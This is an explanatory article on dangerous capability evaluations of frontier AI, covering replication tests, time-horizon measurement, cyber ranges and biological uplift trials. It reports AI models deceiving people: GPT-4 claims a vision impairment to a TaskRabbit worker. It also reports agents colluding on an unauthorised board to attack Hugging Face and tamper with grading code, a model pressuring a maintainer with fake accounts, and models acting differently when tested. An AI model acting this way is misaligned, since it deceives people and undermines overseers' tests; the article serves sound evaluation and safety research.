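# Dangerous capability evaluations for frontier AI

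## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how they came to guide decisions

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Evaluators give the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network or copying itself to a rented server, and record how far it gets. They focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, because these are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

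Developers mostly do not set out to build dangerous capabilities. They train a model on a huge body of text, train it further on feedback, and then find out what it can do. A model that gets better at repairing software flaws, for example, also gets better at exploiting them. The first tests for dangerous capabilities, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, date from early 2023. By late 2026, AI companies, government institutes and independent groups were all running such tests, and several companies had tied decisions about training and release to the results. If a model completes a harmful task, it has the capability. The central difficulty of the field is telling whether a model that fails lacks the capability or the test missed it.

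### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Phishing, which means tricking someone into typing a password into a fake login page, illustrates the difference between capability, propensity and safeguards. A model has the capability if, when nothing restrains it, it could research a particular person, build and host a convincing page, and write an email that gets the person to click. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has the choice. For example, if a user asks it to fetch a file and it lacks the password, it might report that it is stuck, or it might phish a colleague. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stand between a capability and its harmful use. Testing them means checking whether a user who wants to phish somebody can get the model to help.

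The answers can differ for the same model. A very capable model might never phish anyone unprompted but still do it for any user who words the request cleverly. A less capable model might agree immediately and then fail to carry out the attack.

Capability tests therefore usually run with refusals overridden or safeguards off. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave models this phishing task, with a consenting student as the target. In one run the model refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. Each time, a human overseer changed the text, for instance from "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and let the model continue. The researchers wanted to measure ability, not inclination, and to get some idea of what a model could do without refusal training or after a malicious person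 had retrained it. If refusals stay on, a low score could reflect inability, refusal or both, and a developer who mistakes refusal for inability will be unprepared if someone finds a way round the refusals. However, a high score with safeguards off does not show that an ordinary user could get the same help.

### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the team access to several early versions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the set-up in its system card, a safety document that accompanies the model. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether such a program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for calling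 a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at this. But ARC had not had access to the final model, which was better at solving problems and could work with longer texts, and had not been able to fine-tune the model (train it further on the task). OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could judge the released model reliably. One of the earliest published findings that a frontier model lacked a dangerous capability therefore concerned a somewhat weaker model than the one the public got. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) records that ARC Evals also tested Claude before its wider release.

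One episode from the GPT-4 tests became famous. In the system card's short version, the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to have them solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one, and replies that it has a vision impairment.

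The transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, from METR (formerly ARC Evals), shows how much people helped the model. The prompt already stated that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and a fake name. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its clicks and typed back what the screen showed. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been useless. The researcher replaced that reasoning with reasoning that pointed back to the worker. The worker then solved two puzzles, but the second had expired by the time the model entered the answer, and the researcher stopped there.

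METR explained that it gave such help to explore abilities just beyond those of current models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, also stresses the heavy human scaffolding. The episode is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, but it is stronger evidence about deception, since nobody told the model to invent a disability.

The report that Kinniment and colleagues published later in 2023 used a stricter method, in which overseers overrode refusals but did not rescue a model that got stuck. Its subject was "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

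- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The researchers left escaping from the developer's computers off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. They worried that other limits become hard to set beyond ARA, because one would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years, including running fairly simple crimes such as blackmail at enormous scale.

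The team built four agents, each a model joined to software, called a scaffold, that let it take actions over many steps. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was finding a password in a file system. The hardest were the phishing attack and a task that required downloading an open model and retraining it to handle longer texts.

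All 12 tasks were meant to be easier than ARA, so the researchers reasoned that an agent able to survive and spread in the real world could almost certainly do most or all of them. An agent that fails most of them is therefore not capable of ARA. This is an early example of an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing. With this approach, evaluators don't have to stage a real replication. But the tasks can't be used to show that an agent is capable of ARA, because one that passed all 12 might still be far from it.

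The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs and partly completed 3. All nine successes were on the four easiest tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. In the phishing run that the researchers describe at length, the agent researched someone else with the target's name, built an unconvincing login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form. Another agent, asked to ensure that its own program would always restart, issued a command that would have killed the program if it had been running on that machine.

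Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from ARA and that casual users of the same models, without fine-tuning, were highly unlikely to come close. They were just as plain about what they had not shown. Better scaffolds or fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents from the same models. They gave little assurance about the next generation, which they pictured as a hundredfold increase in effective computing power, unless developers also tested during training. They had a hint of the problem in their own data: the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI's extra training had aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. (The released version could also take in a much longer text at once, which may explain part of the gap.)

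OpenAI began testing its own models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% on ARA tasks across 100 trials, though it completed some of the substeps.

### From one test to a programme

Replication is only one way for a model to be dangerous. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes set out what a full programme of tests should cover. They focused on extreme risks, meaning harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

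"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine capabilities. Cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and weapons acquisition are mostly ways of exerting influence or threatening security. Long-horizon planning and AI development (building new AI systems or adapting existing ones) let a model do more with its other abilities. Situational awareness includes the ability to distinguish a test from real use, which would let a model behave differently in each. Self-proliferation is similar to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but also includes breaking out of the local environment.

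"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This first judgement leaves out the model's propensity to cause harm and any safeguards. Those are considered when a developer wants to release a highly dangerous model, which would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Capability tests therefore determine whether a model must meet these demanding requirements.

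Shevlane and colleagues wanted three groups to test models: the developers themselves, outside researchers to whom the developer grants access, and independent auditors, whose findings would feed into a judgement on whether release is safe. They considered developers' own evaluations indispensable because insiders know the model and have deeper access to it, and they called independent auditing under-developed.

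The limitations they listed still apply. A model may have abilities that its developers have not discovered. For example, GPT-3 had been in use for months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Some abilities may appear only at larger scale, so tests on smaller models would miss them. Nobody can list in advance every way a model could cause a disaster, and the outside world can change after the test, for instance when other people build tools that the model can use. People may also trust the results too much.

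The tests also carry risks. Publishing a result can spread the capability, as can sharing the test data or the technique used to elicit it. A company may rush if it learns that a rival's model scored well. If developers train on the tests, deliberately or by accident, the scores become meaningless, much like the emissions results of Volkswagen cars designed to pass the tests. The test itself can also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that, in the extreme case, a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

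In March 2024, Google DeepMind published the first full suite of such tests from a developer. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, meaning a model's ability to reason about and modify itself. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

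### Who runs the tests

ARC Evals, now called METR, became the best-known independent evaluator. According to METR, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took its present name as a separate nonprofit. It now tests models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, and reviews companies' own risk reports.

The UK AI Security Institute is the main government evaluator. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests Claude models for dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action.

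OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to study catastrophic risks from its models, and the team's leadership has changed often. Its head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the work until Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela took another role there. The team had no permanent head by December 2025, when OpenAI advertised the post (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that separate senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is over whether this arrangement still amounts to a team that considers all the risks together.

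### If-then commitments

In 2023, companies began to decide in advance how they would respond to test results. They made if-then commitments, under which a company will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. The measures are usually tighter security around the model's weights, stronger safeguards before release, or a halt.

Anthropic came first, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and, for each, a set of required protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google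 DeepMind in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework based on "critical capability levels". By February 2025, METR's list included policies from eight companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to GovAI, these frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The reasoning is attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will ever help somebody make a biological weapon can still agree on what a company should do if it does. The company can put off the most expensive measures until a model is near the threshold. It also commits itself early, before it has a finished product and customers waiting. Shevlane and colleagues similarly advised developers not to promise investors or customers a release date, so that a worrying result could still delay the release. The weakness is that such a commitment protects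 nobody if the tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

A commitment to pause also has to hold when keeping it puts the developer at a disadvantage. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the industry consensus on risks that Anthropic had once hoped for had not formed. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, recommendations for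 the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments that relate to what competitors do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some also held that no laboratory's safety promises were now worth anything, because they saw no reason for anyone else to make such a commitment if Anthropic could not keep its own.

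Whether Anthropic's argument holds depends on what pausing alone would do. If rivals would carry on, a pause removes a relatively careful developer from the frontier and slows little else. If a pause would push other companies or governments to act, dropping the commitment gives up its main benefit. Nobody has tested which would happen. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when rivals are not stopping. What remains is mainly a duty to report and explain, which can still be worth having if the reports are candid and somebody outside the company reads them closely.

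### A threshold in use: OpenAI's Astra

The hardest case so far for OpenAI's framework came in the summer of 2026. A model reaches the framework's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

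On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI acted once it could no longer argue that Astra lacked Critical capabilities, rather than waiting for proof that it had them. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, put monitors on all of the model's work as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety groups to test it.

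OpenAI made the designation firm on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Among other results, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is striking, but OpenAI's staff still had to judge whether it showed a capability against "many" critical systems. The company also wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited and interpreted the results.

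The delays had more than one cause. OpenAI had stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it raised its security requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Over the same weeks, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. At launch, only a small group of testers was to have the most advanced cyber abilities. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

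A "Critical" rating thus did not rule out release. OpenAI accepted that Astra could do the harmful thing, so its case for release rested on the other two questions: what the model tends to do, and whether people can get it to misbehave. On whether people can get it to misbehave, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra did not refuse, OpenAI relies on automated filters, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and limits on access.

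## Tests of what a model can do by itself: long tasks, AI research and hacking

OpenAI's decision about Astra depended on how much the model could do without human help. The 12 replication tasks of 2023 had measured this only roughly, because nobody could say how much harder one task was than the next. METR later proposed comparing tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Time horizon is relevant to danger because the acts that worry evaluators most, such as developing a weapon or spreading across rented servers, are long and complicated.

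### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a financial program to run much faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. The people were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they worked as fast as they could with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If there are none, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

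Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and runs the agent about six times on each task in the main set, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. A program scores most of them, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

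Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks with many near-copies in the suite.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of h = 16 hours and b = 0.6. A 4-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. It reaches 80% success on tasks of about 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real models. On the same curve, 99% success requires a task of less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

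A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long the model can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure also doesn't mean that the model can do two days of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and the tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, unlike most jobs. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

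The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model may therefore be completely reliable at some dangerous task well beyond its horizon. Where it succeeds half the time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, so an attacker can often use a model that might be too unreliable for an employer.

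### The trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They projected that it would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued. They also said that growth might have sped up in 2024.

By 2026, the usual estimate was that time horizons doubled about every four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly forecasts went out of date. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

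That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR (2026) had added longer tasks in January, but had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes most of the long tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

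On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates.

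The two doubling times produce very different horizons within a couple of years. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon after two years would be about 430 hours (two and a half working months) at the slower rate and about 4,000 hours (two working years) at the faster one. If the faster rate holds, a developer that planned around the slower one could put its security measures in place far too late.

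### How much the numbers can bear

METR has been fairly open about how uncertain the individual horizons are. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter. In a later note, it tested other reasonable modelling choices on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of what the task suite can measure. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, despite the better performance. The logistic curve predicts that a model will almost never fail very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

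The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are noisy too. METR thinks most single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and most expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Most of the alternatives give horizons inside the published confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

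The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%, so the known corrections don't all move the estimates in the same direction.

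The difference arises because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. That is tolerable for forecasting when models will reach a threshold, but much less so for deciding whether a particular model already has. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One possible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

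Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbed again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this account, some of the growth before 2025 came easily, which makes the continued growth afterwards more impressive.

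The harder objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, Naam put the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google. The horizons expected from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

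Naam's comparison figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability kept by the research group Epoch AI, not measured by METR. METR had also expected a large gap. In an experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, so a task that counts as several hours on METR's scale may take an insider under an hour. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own staff would take, this alone could account for much of the factor of 33. Horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates.

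This answers the complaint about the level better than the one about growth. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of slower progress on their messier tasks, but they did not rule it out for the full range of software engineering work. If Naam is right about slower growth, the gap between tests and practice is widening. A trial at Epoch AI also points to a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

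For dangerous capabilities, though, clearly defined tasks may be the relevant ones. An attack on a computer either works or it doesn't, much like a task in METR's suite. Directing a research programme, however, is closer to the work that the suite leaves out.

### Doing AI research

Evaluators test whether models can do AI research because a model that could improve AI by itself might make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, an early attempt to measure this ability, in 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. In one, the contestant repairs a language model with scrambled internal word representations. In another, the contestant uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. Each problem has a numerical score with no obvious maximum, so people and AI agents could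 keep improving their answers. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 tried ideas very quickly but gained little from extra time, while people kept learning about the problem.

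RE-Bench is now mostly of historical interest. METR's suite includes RE-Bench problems as pass-or-fail tasks, and by early 2026 Opus 4.6 passed three of the public problems every time and a fourth in 86% of runs. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had passed the same four in between 0% and 50% of runs. Because the problems were public, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not.

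Besides good engineering, research requires deciding what is worth trying, which a program cannot easily grade. The November suite therefore includes a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation designs were mostly poor. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". A likely reason for the lag is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly where nobody can check the answer quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist,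 welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

So the argument that current models cannot yet run AI research by themselves now depends heavily on tasks that test judgment. This evidence is weak because there are only a few such tasks, METR's own staff graded the designs, and the best model is already at the borderline. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, said that this kind of work is much harder to study and especially to quantify.

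### Hacking: from puzzles to networks

Early hacking tests used "capture the flag" puzzles from security competitions, in which the player has to get past the defences of a small program or website and find a hidden piece of text. Andy Zhang and colleagues collected 40 of them in *Cybench* (2024) and recorded how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one, which was almost 25 hours for the hardest. Without hints, the best agents of the time solved only puzzles that the fastest team had solved in 11 minutes or less.

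Unlike someone solving a puzzle, who knows it was built with a solution, someone attacking a company has to string many steps together without knowing which will work. A cyber range tests this kind of attack on a simulated network, where the model starts from a limited position and tries to take over the whole system. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small range, which had weak defences.

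Less than eight months later, two models also solved the institute's hardest range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute had hardened without deliberately planting a way to break in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

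The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result doesn't show that the attack would have got past an alert security team, and the extra access makes it harder to say how the models would have done from the intended starting point. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the range was still a serious test, and at that price an attacker with such a model could afford many attempts. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

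The most realistic test uses software that people rely on. The flaws that Astra found in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system were real ones that nobody had planted for a test. A success on real software is hard to dispute, but a failure is less informative than on a range, because the evaluators usually don't know whether there was a flaw to find.

### The hazard of testing

These tests have capable models carry out attacks, often with the safeguards off, and in July 2026 two of them reached real targets. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was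 scored.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how, on 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers. The five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Agents that can do this can also interfere with tests of how dangerous they are.

In the UK institute's incident, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during a test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

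Evaluators learned something about propensity from a test designed to measure capability. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

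## Experiments with people: biological weapons, persuasion and the risk a release adds

Evaluators can test hacking by letting a model attack a simulated network and seeing how far it gets. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work that a person has to do, so for that risk they measure how much the model helps people. This help, called uplift, is the difference in outcome between people randomly given access to an AI model and people who have only the internet. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

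### Why test scores don't measure uplift

AI models overtook experts on biology questions some time ago. Experts average about 22% on one virology test that includes images. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card. But experts wrote those questions in technical language and supplied the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

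Novices also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and they have to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that ordinary laboratory work involves many failed experiments and ambiguous images. Existing tests may miss these because their images come from published papers.

Even on computer-based tasks, a person using a model can score differently from the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of such tasks. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best performance the models could give.

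### Plans and protocols

The first trials tested how well people could plan a biological attack. In January 2024, OpenAI gave written tasks about making a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The research institute RAND had small teams plan a fictional attack over seven weeks, and graders found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

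Anthropic's 2025 trial had a different result. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. The control group averaged 25%, while the group using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high. Each average had a margin of about 13 points. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's capability threshold for biological weapons, and released Opus 4 under stricter protections. The exact ratio means little with groups this small, but Anthropic didn't need a precise one to conclude that it couldn't rule out the danger.

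A protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to practice than a plan. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance of success, which is 2.7 times as likely. If half the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean an 82% chance, only 1.6 times as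 likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances only when success is rare.

Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview used biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than a control group of six with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8.

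The results for the older models in the same comparison are a reason not to read much into small differences. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, worse than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group using Opus 4.5. Each group had ten people, and the earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later group had three.

### Novices in a laboratory

Results from real laboratories are much scarcer. UK AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates or comparison group for this finding. The link between use and success could also exist because determined people both ask more questions and work harder.

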